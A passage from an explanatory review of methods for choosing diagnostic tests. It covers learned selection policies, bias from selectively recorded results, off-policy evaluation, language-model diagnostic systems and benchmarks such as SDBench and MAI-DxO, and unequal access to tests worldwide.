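Because the teacher chooses with hindsight, copying only its first choice can mislead the student. Suppose that test A is slightly better for 60 of 100 similar patients and test B is far better for the other 40. The student would learn to pick A, although B is better on average. Meng and colleagues reduce this problem by training the student on the scores of all the tests, which reflect how much better one test is than another. This change, together with a second training task, raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on average.

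Even a perfect student could not match the teacher, because two patients can have identical results so far and still need different tests next, and only the teacher has the information to tell them apart. Meng and colleagues estimate that a student can reproduce only about 30% to 50% of the teacher's choices, depending on the dataset. Much of the benefit remains when the teacher is given the test results but not the diagnosis, since the resulting student was only about one point less accurate.

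The paper's main medical test used seven sources of information on 560 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Experts set the cost of each source by how hard it is to obtain: 2 each for a pathology report and tissue images, 3 for gene mutations, 4 for each of three other molecular tests, and 0 for basic clinical data. The student achieved 90% of the possible gain in accuracy for less than a quarter of the total cost of 19. In the published examples, the first source chosen is always the pathology report. Such a report often contains the pathologist's own conclusion, which may explain why the student gained so much accuracy at such a low cost.

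Cost has a limited role in this method. The student orders the highest-ranked test that fits within the remaining budget, so it would choose a test costing 4 over one costing 2 that is almost as good. It also cannot stop early and keeps ordering tests until it can't afford another.

### How do the methods compare?

Meng and colleagues compared their student with DIME, random choice and AACO, a method that looks up similar past patients and checks which further tests would have helped them. The figures below are accuracies averaged over several budgets. The heart dataset has 297 patients and three levels of disease severity.

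| Method | Heart disease | Glioma |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained by a teacher | 0.642 | 0.804 |
| Similar past patients (AACO) | 0.637 | 0.797 |
| Learned information gain (DIME) | 0.612 | 0.781 |
| Random choice | 0.628 | 0.761 |

The student's lead over AACO is less than one percentage point, while glioma accuracy varied by about four points between test splits. On the heart data, choosing examinations at random worked better than DIME. The student trains in 5 to 10 minutes, compared with one to three hours for reinforcement learning.

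Schütz and colleagues ran a broader comparison and found that greedy methods were often among the best. Reinforcement learning was unstable to train and usually did worse than AACO. On some datasets, including one on diabetes and one on deaths in intensive care, giving everyone the same fixed set of tests worked about as well as any adaptive policy. In *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data*, Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues (2026) later measured the difference using six methods on eight datasets, four of them medical. A good fixed set scored 0.732 on average, the best adaptive method scored 0.758, and three of the six methods did worse than the fixed set.

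Looking ahead can still help a lot on some datasets. Schütz and colleagues built an artificial problem in which one feature contains no information about the answer but shows which of five groups of features does. A greedy policy needs 8.9 features on average to determine the answer, and the best policy needs 3.25. One reinforcement-learning method learned to select the key feature, though not always first, while JAFA never selected it. Few real datasets seem to have this structure, which fits Bingham's finding that most combinations of hospital tests have little synergy.

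These comparisons provide little evidence about monetary costs, because Schütz and colleagues assigned every feature the same cost in most of their experiments, and Bernardino and colleagues used real prices for only one dataset.

### Records hold only the tests that doctors ordered

All of these experiments started from complete records, so the program could reveal the result of any examination the policy selected. In a hospital's records, however, there is no result to reveal if a new policy selects a PET scan that the patient's doctor never ordered.

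How to handle a missing result depends on why it is missing. If a laboratory loses one sample in ten by accident, the results are "missing completely at random". If doctors order scans based on a memory score in the record, the scans are "missing at random", a confusing name that means the record explains who was tested. Doctors may also base the decision on something they noticed but did not write down, for instance that the woman kept looking to her daughter for answers. If that behaviour is related to what the scan would show, the scans are "missing not at random".

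Even when results are missing from the training records by chance, a policy can learn to choose the wrong tests. Rezvan and colleagues give an example with a budget of 2. A first test, costing 1, shows which of two follow-up tests will settle the diagnosis, and the follow-up also costs 1. A shortcut test costs 2 and is right 75% of the time. The best policy is to order the first test and then the right follow-up, which is always correct. But suppose 60% of the results are missing from the training records. After the first test, the follow-up result is then available in only 40% of cases and the program has to guess in the rest, so this route appears to be right only 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70% of the time. The policy therefore learns to order the shortcut test, and training on more records of the same kind will not correct this.

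One remedy for missing results is to learn only from complete records, but these become rare as the number of tests grows. With ten tests and 60% of results missing, about one record in 9,500 is complete. The other remedy is to fill the gaps with simulated results from a generative model. Rezvan and colleagues prove that the amount of data this requires grows with the number of tests a policy may order, not with the number that exist.

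They also removed 70% of the training results at random from their eight datasets and trained the six methods again, allowing them to order only the tests that remained in each record:

| Method | Complete records | 70% of results missing |
|---|---|---|
| AACO (similar past patients) | 0.758 | 0.696 |
| GDFS (greedy) | 0.745 | 0.686 |
| OL (reinforcement learning) | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| JAFA (reinforcement learning) | 0.707 | 0.635 |
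| DIME (greedy) | 0.705 | 0.703 |
| ODIN (reinforcement learning) | 0.667 | 0.658 |

DIME ranked next to last on complete records but first when most results were missing. Missing results tend to reduce performance more for methods that plan several tests ahead, because these methods need records that contain the whole sequence. Filling the gaps with simulated results recovered part of the lost performance in many cases but made some methods worse. The loss is probably larger in practice than in this experiment, because the predictor here learned from complete records before the results were removed.

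Rarely ordered tests have a further disadvantage. Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*, use the example of spinal fluid in Alzheimer's disease, which doctors sample mainly in high-risk patients because the procedure is invasive. A model that has seen few spinal-fluid results makes uncertain predictions from them. The total uncertainty after a test is

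$$H = U_a + U_e$$

where $U_a$ is the uncertainty that would remain however many records the model had, and $U_e$ comes from having too few. A policy that scores tests by $H$ counts the shortage of records against the test, so spinal fluid looks less informative than it is. Kobayashi and colleagues estimate $U_a$ separately and score tests by that alone. On intensive-care records with real gaps, this made the estimated values more accurate but did not improve the choice between policies.

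### Judging a new policy from old records

Before a hospital adopts a policy, it needs to know how many wrong diagnoses to expect and how much the tests will cost. Off-policy evaluation estimates both from records of patients whose doctors chose the tests. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) found that the evaluations in earlier papers were generally biased or made poor use of the data. Some papers filled in each missing result with an average value. Others let the policy order only tests that were in the record, and did not correct for this restriction.

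Weighting is the easiest correction to follow with numbers. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have poor memory scores, and 60% of them would have a positive scan, compared with 10% of the other 800. If everyone were scanned, 200 scans would be positive, or 20%. But doctors scan 160 of the patients with poor scores and only 80 of the others, so 96 + 8 = 104 of the 240 recorded scans are positive, or 43%. Weighting corrects this by counting each scanned patient as 1 divided by their probability of being scanned. Each scanned patient with a poor score then counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, and each of the others as 1/0.1 = 10. The weighted number of positive scans is 96 × 1.25 + 8 × 10 = 200 in 1,000, the same as if everyone were scanned.

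For a sequence of tests, each record's weight is a product over the steps:

$$\rho = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_t \mid s_{t-1})}$$

The top of each fraction is the probability that the new policy would make the recorded choice, and the bottom is the probability that the doctor would. The average of $\rho$ times the cost of errors estimates what errors would cost under the new policy. When the policy and the doctors disagree, the weights can become very large, and the estimate then depends mostly on a few patients.

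A second approach, the direct method, fits a model that predicts the eventual cost from each state and choice. Its estimates are steadier, but they are wrong if the model is wrong. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches and, with enough data, give the right answer if either the weights or the cost model is correct.

Imputation fills in missing test results so that the new policy can be run on the completed records. Filling each gap with the average result makes patients look more alike than they are. Multiple imputation preserves the variation by drawing several plausible values for each gap, but it requires a good model of how the results are related.

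Von Kleist and colleagues set out what these corrections assume:

| Assumption | Meaning | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No unobserved confounding | The record contains everything that influenced the choice of tests | The doctor acted on something unrecorded |
| No direct effect | Testing does not change the patient's condition | An invasive heart scan causes bleeding |
| Positivity | Doctors sometimes ordered the tests that the new policy wants | The hospital has never had the scanner |

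The standard forms of weighting by the doctors' choices and of the direct method need the first and third assumptions. Imputation needs the second, and can sometimes work when the first fails in certain ways. If the first two both fail, no method can, in general, answer the question from the records. When both hold, von Kleist and colleagues can use the data more efficiently. They replay the new policy on each old record, block the tests that have no result, and reweight the replays to undo the effect of blocking. A record is then useful if it contains the results of the tests the policy would order, even if the doctor ordered them in a different sequence. They note that a similar idea made the use of data 50 times as efficient in related work on treatment decisions.

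*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023) adapts these estimators to test results that do not change over time. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) shows that a model can also recover a test's information gain from incomplete records, under much the same assumptions.

### Learning a policy from selective records

The same corrections can help to train a policy. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning*, estimate for each patient how much a further test would change the total of prediction loss and testing cost:

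$$\Phi = \hat{\Delta} + w\,(T - \hat{\Delta})$$

$\hat{\Delta}$ is a model's prediction of that change. $T$ is the actual change, which is known only if the patient had the test. The weight $w$ is 1 divided by the probability of being tested for patients who had the test, and 0 for everyone else. If the model is right, the term in brackets averages zero, so errors in the weights don't bias the estimate. The same term cancels the model's errors on average if the weights are right. The policy orders the test when the estimated change is negative, meaning that the total falls.

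Zhou and colleagues tried this on 743 men with suspected prostate cancer, 151 of whom had a clinically significant cancer. Every man had a free risk score based on routine data, and the policy could add a blood test at a cost of 0.012, a urine test at 0.024, or both, with costs on the same scale as the prediction loss. Its tests cost an average of 0.0287 per man, 20% less than giving everyone both tests, with almost the same prediction loss. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of significant cancers, it correctly ruled out significant cancer in about 59% of the men who didn't have it, who might then avoid a biopsy.

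All the men had had both tests and a biopsy, but the researchers hid some of the results using a rule that depended only on recorded information. The assumption of no unobserved confounding was therefore true by design. The trial shows that the method works when this main assumption holds, but not whether it holds in hospital records. A simple logistic regression, fitted to the complete data and using both tests for everyone, had a lower total loss than the policy, although the regression was worse at ranking the men by risk.

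In the scan example, a single unrecorded reason for testing can make the weighted estimate wrong. Suppose doctors chose the 80 scanned patients with good memory scores partly because these patients seemed confused in conversation, and 24 of them had positive scans instead of 8. The weighted estimate becomes 96 × 1.25 + 24 × 10 = 360 in 1,000, or 36%. The true figure is still 20%, and no one could detect the error from the records.

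The diagnosis itself can be missing for the same reason. Von Kleist and colleagues assume that every record contains the true diagnosis, but an untested patient may have an undetected disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem in the prediction of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. In its simulations, selective testing could reverse a model's ranking of patients by risk. Weighting by recorded information made no difference. Weighting that included the hidden reason for testing restored a useful ranking (area under the curve 0.638), but a hospital could not do this because its records do not contain that reason.

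The surest remedy is to collect better data, either by giving a group of patients all the tests, as the prostate trial did, or by choosing at random who gets an optional test. Both methods cost money and expose some patients to tests they may not need. The district hospital could not learn how useful a PET scan is even from perfect records of its own patients, because it has never been able to order one. It would have to learn that from other hospitals, whose patients may differ from its own.

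## How well do language models choose examinations, and what do they spend?

The methods in the previous section learn from hospital records, so they can choose only among the tests in those records. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has learned from a huge amount of text, some of it medical, and can suggest a next examination for almost any complaint without seeing local records. But nobody has given it a price list or a table of test sensitivities, so it may order tests that sound sensible but add little information.

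### How Microsoft's benchmark works

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) measures both accuracy and spending. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built it from 304 cases in the New England Journal of Medicine, which picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive. The model starts with only two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, they describe a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antimicrobial drugs have not helped her.

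Everything else comes from a second language model, the gatekeeper, which has the full case file, including the diagnosis. The gatekeeper answers specific questions and gives test results without interpreting them. It rejects vague requests, so a model has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work". If a finding would settle the diagnosis by itself, the gatekeeper reveals it only when the model orders the exact test that shows it. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

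Once the model gives its final diagnosis, a third language model, the judge, compares it with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The judge is o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI that also produced the best diagnoses, so it might have favoured its own answers. To check the judge's scores, physicians graded 56 diagnoses from Microsoft's best system and 56 from doctors. They disagreed with the judge about five of the 112, and in four of those they found it too strict.

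Another program matches each test to a US billing code to find its price. A visit ends when the model orders a test, so asking the patient more questions afterward adds another $300 visit charge.

### Five doctors in one model

Nori and colleagues also built the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors discussing the case:

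| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Lists the three most likely diagnoses with probabilities and updates them after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses |
| Dr. Challenger | Points out evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it |
| Dr. Stewardship | Argues for cheaper tests that give the same information and vetoes expensive ones of little use |
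| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

After the discussion, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis. The roles roughly match the parts of calculating an examination's value. Dr. Hypothesis supplies the probabilities, Dr. Test-Chooser looks for information and Dr. Stewardship weighs the cost. However, the model does the weighing in words, with no formula to keep it consistent between patients.

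The system's cheapest mode answers from the opening sentences alone. Another mode can ask questions but not order tests. A budgeted mode estimates the cost of each order and lets the panel cancel tests once the cost is known. The most expensive mode runs several panels in parallel and has another panel choose the final diagnosis.

One case shows how the discussion can save money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. With only a basic prompt, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in a hospital in its first round and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed the poisoning, and the total was $795.

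### Accuracy and cost in the 2025 preprint

The preprint, which Nori and colleagues first released in June 2025, gives these results. All three versions of MAI-DxO in the table use o3:

| Who chose the examinations | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, basic prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
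| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians worked in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. They spent about 12 minutes on each case, asking 6.6 questions and ordering 7.2 tests on average, and the best of them got 41% right. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. This difference probably doesn't inflate the models' results in the comparison, because the models tended to do better on the recent cases. Most of those cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them.

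MAI-DxO with a budget was about as accurate as o3 alone and spent 69% less, so most of o3's spending was unnecessary. Nori and colleagues read cases on which the two disagreed and found that o3 with the basic prompt ordered tests that were reasonable for its candidate diagnoses, but did not seem to compare tests by how much they would reduce uncertainty per dollar.

With the five roles, o3's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.9%. This rise was not statistically significant, although the fall in cost was. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average improvement across all the models was 11 percentage points. Some of the weaker models had spent little because they considered fewer diseases and never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one.

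In the table, removing the budget raises accuracy by 2.0 percentage points and cost by $2,339 per case, or about $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Moving from the budgeted version to several panels raises accuracy by 5.6 points and cost by $4,788 per case, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. These estimates are rough, because 2 points on 304 cases is only six patients.

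### The 2026 results

Microsoft's researchers published the final paper in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on the journal cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). A Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the figures for both sets of cases:

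| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians without references | Physicians with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 22% | 36% |

On a second set, drawn from US emergency-department records, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

In the preprint, physicians could not use search engines, textbooks or other references, mainly because they might have found the published cases online. That made the comparison unfair to them. Letting them look things up raised their accuracy by 14 points, which closed less than a quarter of the gap.

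The emergency-department set matters more for everyday medicine because its complaints are more common. The physicians did better on it and the system did slightly worse, so the system's lead fell from 47 points to 33, which is still large.

The size of the savings is less clear because reports differ on the comparison. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the system had lower estimated testing costs on both sets. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts those costs at a half to a third of the physicians' costs, while 박 gives the same fractions relative to existing systems. If the comparison is with physicians, the saving has grown considerably since the preprint, where the budgeted version spent 19% less than physicians.

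IT之家 also reports that stronger underlying models accounted for much of the improvement, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best, and that Microsoft's orchestration added to it. This fits the preprint, in which the five roles changed o3's spending much more than its accuracy.

The physicians were still generalists, and 박 cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would handle such difficult cases in a real hospital. EconoTimes notes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that the results also come from a simulation, which cannot show whether patients would benefit. Microsoft has arranged to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

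### A hospital where every test is available

In SDBench, a model can order any test and get a result straight away, even if the published case never mentioned that test. If the woman with memory trouble were one of the cases, the model would be charged the list price of a PET scan, but the benchmark would not count her journey of several hours to get it. Nori and colleagues write that a practical system must consider factors such as travel, waiting times and the local availability of tests, which their benchmark leaves out.

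The invented results may also be more reliable than real ones. A real memory test with a sensitivity of 80% misses a fifth of the people with the disease. The gatekeeper is given the diagnosis and invents findings that fit it, so it may rarely produce the misleading results that real tests do. The physicians who reviewed its responses were looking for leaked answers, not for results that were unrealistically accurate.

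The released version works the same way. *SDBench*, the website for the code and data by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a gatekeeper that invents missing results and an agent that must commit to a diagnosis. The website lists only two scores, diagnostic accuracy and the cost of the tests. Under this scoring, a model that is only 10% sure of its best guess loses nothing by giving it, so SDBench cannot show whether a model would answer "unknown" when it should.

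None of the journal patients is healthy or has a harmless condition, so the preprint could not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in ordinary practice. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients with some complaint have a serious disease, and a scan has 95% sensitivity and specificity. Scanning everyone finds 19 of the 20 but also raises false alarms for 49 people without the disease. SDBench would miss this harm because it has no such patients, so the same thoroughness looks like good judgement there.

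### Do language models spend more than doctors?

On the journal cases, o3 with a basic prompt spent 2.6 times as much as the physicians. When it was given five roles and a budget, it spent 19% less than the physicians. Spending can therefore depend on how a model is set up, so studies with opposite findings about whether language models save money can both be right.

The prompt makes a large difference. The basic prompt told the model to gather enough information to reach a diagnosis and did not mention money. MAI-DxO has a role devoted to cost, yet without a budget it spent 60% more than the physicians. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, warns that a system without cost limits might order every possible test.

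An extra scan may well find the answer in a difficult case, but many patients with a headache or a cough need no scan, and a model that investigates all of them thoroughly will add costs with little benefit. The savings on SDBench's difficult cases therefore do not show how a language model would affect costs in a family doctor's practice.

The third difference is that the doctors' costs leave out the tests that would follow a referral. A family doctor who could not solve one of these cases would refer the patient to a specialist, who would order more tests. In SDBench, the doctor guesses and the case ends. Dividing each average cost by the accuracy gives about $14,900 per correct diagnosis for the physicians, $10,000 for o3 and $3,000 for MAI-DxO with a budget. By this measure, even o3 on its own was cheaper than the physicians. None of these figures includes the cost of treating a patient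 for the wrong disease.

### Choosing the tests or interpreting them?

A wrong diagnosis in SDBench could mean that the model ordered the wrong tests or that it misread the results of the right ones. *DYNAMICDX* (Li, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that separates these two errors. It contains 71 short videos of patients with neurological signs such as tremor, each from a published case report. The model sees 32 frames from the video, asks all its questions about the patient's history, orders all its tests, and then gives a diagnosis. The benchmark does not count costs.

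Li and colleagues marked the decisive tests in each case, meaning those that supported the diagnosis or ruled out an alternative. They then ran the models without the video, with the video, and with the video plus the results of the decisive tests:

| Model | No video | Video | Video and decisive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23.9% | 46.5% | 93.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 33.8% | 73.2% |
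| MiMo-v2.5 | 8.5% | 22.5% | 78.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.9% | 25.4% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 2.8% | 22.5% | 81.7% |

When the models started with only the video, the tests they ordered produced just 16% to 29% of the decisive results. When they were given all the decisive results, most models made the correct diagnosis about four times in five. Choosing tests was therefore a much bigger problem than interpreting them. The last column probably overstates what better choices could achieve, because a list containing only the tests that mattered is itself a clue to the diagnosis.

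A clinician who watched the same videos got 35.2% right, more than every model except GPT-5.6-luna. With only 71 cases, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the ranking is uncertain. The clinician ordered 3.1 tests per patient, while the models' averages ranged from 3.5 to 8.5. The models' higher test counts are consistent with what o3 did with a basic prompt, but here the extra tests often didn't include the ones that mattered.

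The video helped mainly by leading the models to better tests. Li and colleagues replayed the final step of each consultation with some of the evidence swapped. Replacing the test results with those the model had ordered without the video reduced accuracy by 12.1 points. Replacing the patient's history reduced it by only 0.3 points, partly because the case records contain answers to few of the questions the models asked. Showing the frames again at the final step added 3.1 points.

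Even when a model described the movement correctly, the true cause was on its initial list of possible diseases only 18.9% of the time. When Li and colleagues added possible causes from the medical literature to the list, two of the five models became significantly more accurate. But much of the benefit came from having a longer list, since adding the same number of unrelated causes also helped. These models seem to consider too few diseases before ordering tests, a problem Dr. Challenger is meant to correct.

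Ordering tests one round at a time did not reliably help either. When Li and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, GPT-5.6-luna rose from 46.5% to 52.1%, but Gemma-4-31B fell from 33.8% to 26.8%. Of the other three models, two improved and one got worse. An ideal reasoner would never do worse when allowed to adapt, because it could order the same tests as before. With 71 cases, some of these changes may be due to chance.

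DynamicDx also contains invented results. Annotators or a language model were given the confirmed diagnosis and filled the gaps in each record with values they expected for that disease. When Li and colleagues neutralised these values, the average benefit of the video fell from 14.9 points to 10.1. Invented results can therefore help a model, and SDBench may have the same problem because its gatekeeper also has the answer.

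### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

If language models have medical knowledge but weigh tests poorly, one remedy is to have them supply the probabilities and use ordinary code to weigh the tests. ACTMED, the system presented in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025), works this way. Like EDDI, it simulates test results before choosing a test, but it uses a language model for the simulation and needs no hospital records for training.

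Suppose ACTMED is checking a patient for hepatitis C. The language model first estimates the probability of the disease, $p$. For each available test, it then imagines $M$ plausible results and estimates the probability again after each one, giving $p_1, \ldots, p_M$. The program scores test $a$ by how far these results would move the estimate on average:

$$I(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{p} + (1-p_j)\ln\frac{1-p_j}{1-p}\right]$$

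The term in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the result leaves the probabilities unchanged. After the patient has the test with the highest score, the program adds the real result to the record and starts again.

This score equals the expected information gain if the imagined probabilities average out to the starting one. A language model's often don't, and the two scores can then disagree. If a disease starts at 5% and a result would raise it to 50%, entropy goes up from 0.29 bits to 1, so by that measure the result makes things worse. The divergence is 0.83 nats (1.20 bits), a large gain, which makes more sense because a doctor would very much want to know about that result.

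In one hepatitis example, the liver enzyme AST scored 0.316 in the first round, well ahead of the other tests. After the AST result, no remaining test scored more than 0.028. ACTMED can stop at such a point. Its stopping rule compares the best score with the effect of moving the estimate part of the way towards 50%. At a setting of 0.5, a patient whose estimate is 70% gets another test only if the expected shift is at least as large as a move from 70% to 60%.

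Using 50% as the dividing line is a weakness, because it is the right treatment threshold only if missing the disease is exactly as bad as treating someone who does not have it. For the patient in the earlier example, whose threshold was 20%, the rule could stop testing too soon.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested ACTMED with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, on about 1,000 patients. The three main tasks were to detect chronic kidney disease, hepatitis C and diabetes, with at most three tests per patient. Both models were nearly perfect on kidney disease. On hepatitis C and diabetes, ACTMED was more accurate than the same models choosing their own tests. It was also more accurate than the models were when given every result, another sign that extra findings can mislead them.

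With the strictest stopping setting, the average number of tests fell well below three:

| Model | Hepatitis C | Diabetes | Kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.27 | 1.69 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.48 | 1.90 | 1.28 |

Averaged over the three diseases, this is 44% fewer tests for GPT-4o and 48% fewer for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers report accuracy comparable to or better than that of the simpler methods, which always used three tests.

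When the language models chose tests directly, their choices were much like a fixed checklist. They strongly favoured the three tests they had rated best before seeing any patient, and for diabetes they ordered almost nothing else. The comparisons of learned policies showed that a good checklist is hard to outperform, but a hospital can follow one without a language model.

Three clinicians and two senior medical students reviewed 450 of ACTMED's decisions and judged 94.5% of them clinically reasonable. However, a reasonable test may not be the best one. With a basic prompt, o3 also ordered reasonable tests but spent 2.6 times as much as the physicians.

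The experiments gave every test the same cost, so they don't measure how much money ACTMED would spend. ACTMED can account for prices by dividing each test's score by the logarithm of its price. This greatly understates the cost of expensive tests, since a $1,000 scan counts as only three times as costly as a $10 blood test. A hospital would probably want to change that formula. It would also need a capable language model, because weaker ones did not simulate test results accurately enough.

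### Training a separate program to decide when to stop

A language model can also make the diagnosis while a separate component chooses the tests. *ActiveMedAgent* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small neural network, the controller, which takes as input the model's probabilities and the amount spent so far. The controller then either requests another source of information or prompts the model for its ranked list of diagnoses.

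The controller learns from past cases with known diagnoses. Each step earns a score that depends on the position, or rank, of the true diagnosis in the model's list:

$$u = \frac{1}{r_{\text{after}}} - \frac{1}{r_{\text{before}}} - \lambda\,\hat{c}$$

Here $r$ is the rank of the true diagnosis before or after the new information, and $\hat{c}$ is the cost as a fraction of the most expensive source's cost. Moving the true diagnosis from second place to first gains 0.5, while moving it from fifth to second gains only 0.3. Ma and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a gain of 0.5 is just enough to offset the cost of the most expensive source.

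The main test used picture-based cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. These are different from the cases in SDBench. The model starts with a short description and can request examination findings, investigation results and the image. GPT-4o gave these results:

| Who decided what to request | Correct diagnoses | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (opening description only) | 20.7% | $0 |
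| GPT-4o itself | 23.2% | $393 |
| The controller | 48.3% | $721 |
| Nobody (all information supplied) | 46.7% | $1,125 |

GPT-4o stopped too early when left to decide for itself. It diagnosed every case before seeing all the available information, and was barely more accurate than with the opening description alone. In SDBench, o3 had the opposite problem and ordered too many tests. A cost warning that helps one model could therefore make another worse.

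The controller's accuracy is within the margin of error of the accuracy with all the information, so its advantage would be lower cost. The reported saving of 36% is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure for how often the controller stopped early, which is only 24.7% of cases. If the other 75.3% used all the information at $1,125 each, the average cost would be at least about $847 per case, and the saving would be at most about 25%.

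Ma and colleagues counted 175 cases, across three datasets and two models, in which the model diagnosed correctly with the controller but wrongly when given all the information. In one ophthalmology example, the model was right after two sources costing $120 and wrong after all four, which cost $570. However, the "diagnosis" was a list of retinal findings, and one of the two sources was called "biomarker hints", so that source may have nearly revealed the answer.

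A more serious problem is that, in the main experiments, the system uses a source's actual contents to decide whether to request it. It shows them to the language model and measures how much the model's uncertainty falls. If the fall is too small to justify the cost, the system stops and does not pay for the source. A hospital cannot see a scan before ordering it, so the reported results are probably too good.

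Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem by estimating a source's value from the reasons the language model gives for wanting it. On the journal cases with two distractors added, accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 62.5% for the system that looks ahead at the real contents. This small difference suggests that the controller does not depend entirely on seeing results early.

The paper also reports that ActiveMedAgent got 62.5% of the picture cases correct and requested 2.0 sources per case, while MAI-DxO got 61.0% correct and requested 3.5. For this comparison, Ma and colleagues replaced each of MAI-DxO's free-form requests with the nearest source on a fixed list. MAI-DxO therefore could not ask the patient one specific question before ordering any tests, the step that had saved money in the hand sanitizer case.

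## What changes when the hospital cannot run an examination?

Most of the plans so far assume the hospital can run any test the model chooses. The district hospital has no PET scanner, so a plan that depends on one will fail there. Such a plan can also include tests that aren't worth doing well before it reaches the missing scan, because some tests are only useful if another can follow them.

### How unequal is access to tests?

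The Lancet Commission on diagnostics, an expert group, reported in October 2021 that 47% of the world's people have little or no access to diagnostics, according to Green Templeton College's *Transforming access to diagnostics*. Devex's *An international alliance to solve diagnostics' low-visibility issue?* reports that one of the commission's suggested goals is for 90% of people to have basic tests within two hours of home.

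*Availability of essential diagnostics in ten low-income and middle-income countries* (Yadav, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used surveys of 8,512 hospitals and clinics to measure the availability of 16 types of test. It counted a test as available if the site offered it and a surveyor saw all the equipment in working order, or if records showed that the site sent samples elsewhere. Median availability was 19% in basic clinics, 49% in larger clinics and 68% in hospitals. Among hospitals, 92% could test for malaria, but only 6% could do a CT scan. Country medians ranged from 15% in Bangladesh to 90% in Namibia.

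Those surveys date from 2004 to 2018, but newer evidence also shows large gaps. *Evaluating the nationwide availability of essential diagnostics for tuberculosis*, a survey in India, found no state where even half the facilities had a working X-ray service. *Diagnostic completeness* reports that fewer than 10% of primary health facilities in rural Tanzania and Uganda offer basic microbiology.

Access differs most between high-income and low-income countries for advanced scanners. *Global disparities in access to diagnostics and therapies*, a review of lung-cancer care, cites International Atomic Energy Agency figures of 27.10 MRI scanners per million people in high-income countries and 0.18 in low-income countries. For combined PET and CT scanners, the figures are 3.43 and 0.01, which means about one scanner per 100 million people in low-income countries. A patient with memory trouble in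 one of these countries may be unable to get a PET scan even by travelling to another hospital.

### Four kinds of unavailable test

A test is available if this hospital can run it for this patient in time to matter. It can be unavailable for four reasons:

| Reason | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital never has the test | No PET scanner | Years |
| The test is down or closed | No technician at night | Hours to months |
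| This patient cannot have it | MRI with certain metal implants | Often for life |
| Only another site has it | PET scan several hours away | Until the patient gets there |

A model needs more information than "unavailable" to choose between waiting, ordering another test and sending the patient away. If the laboratory opens at eight, for example, waiting until morning may be best for a stable patient.

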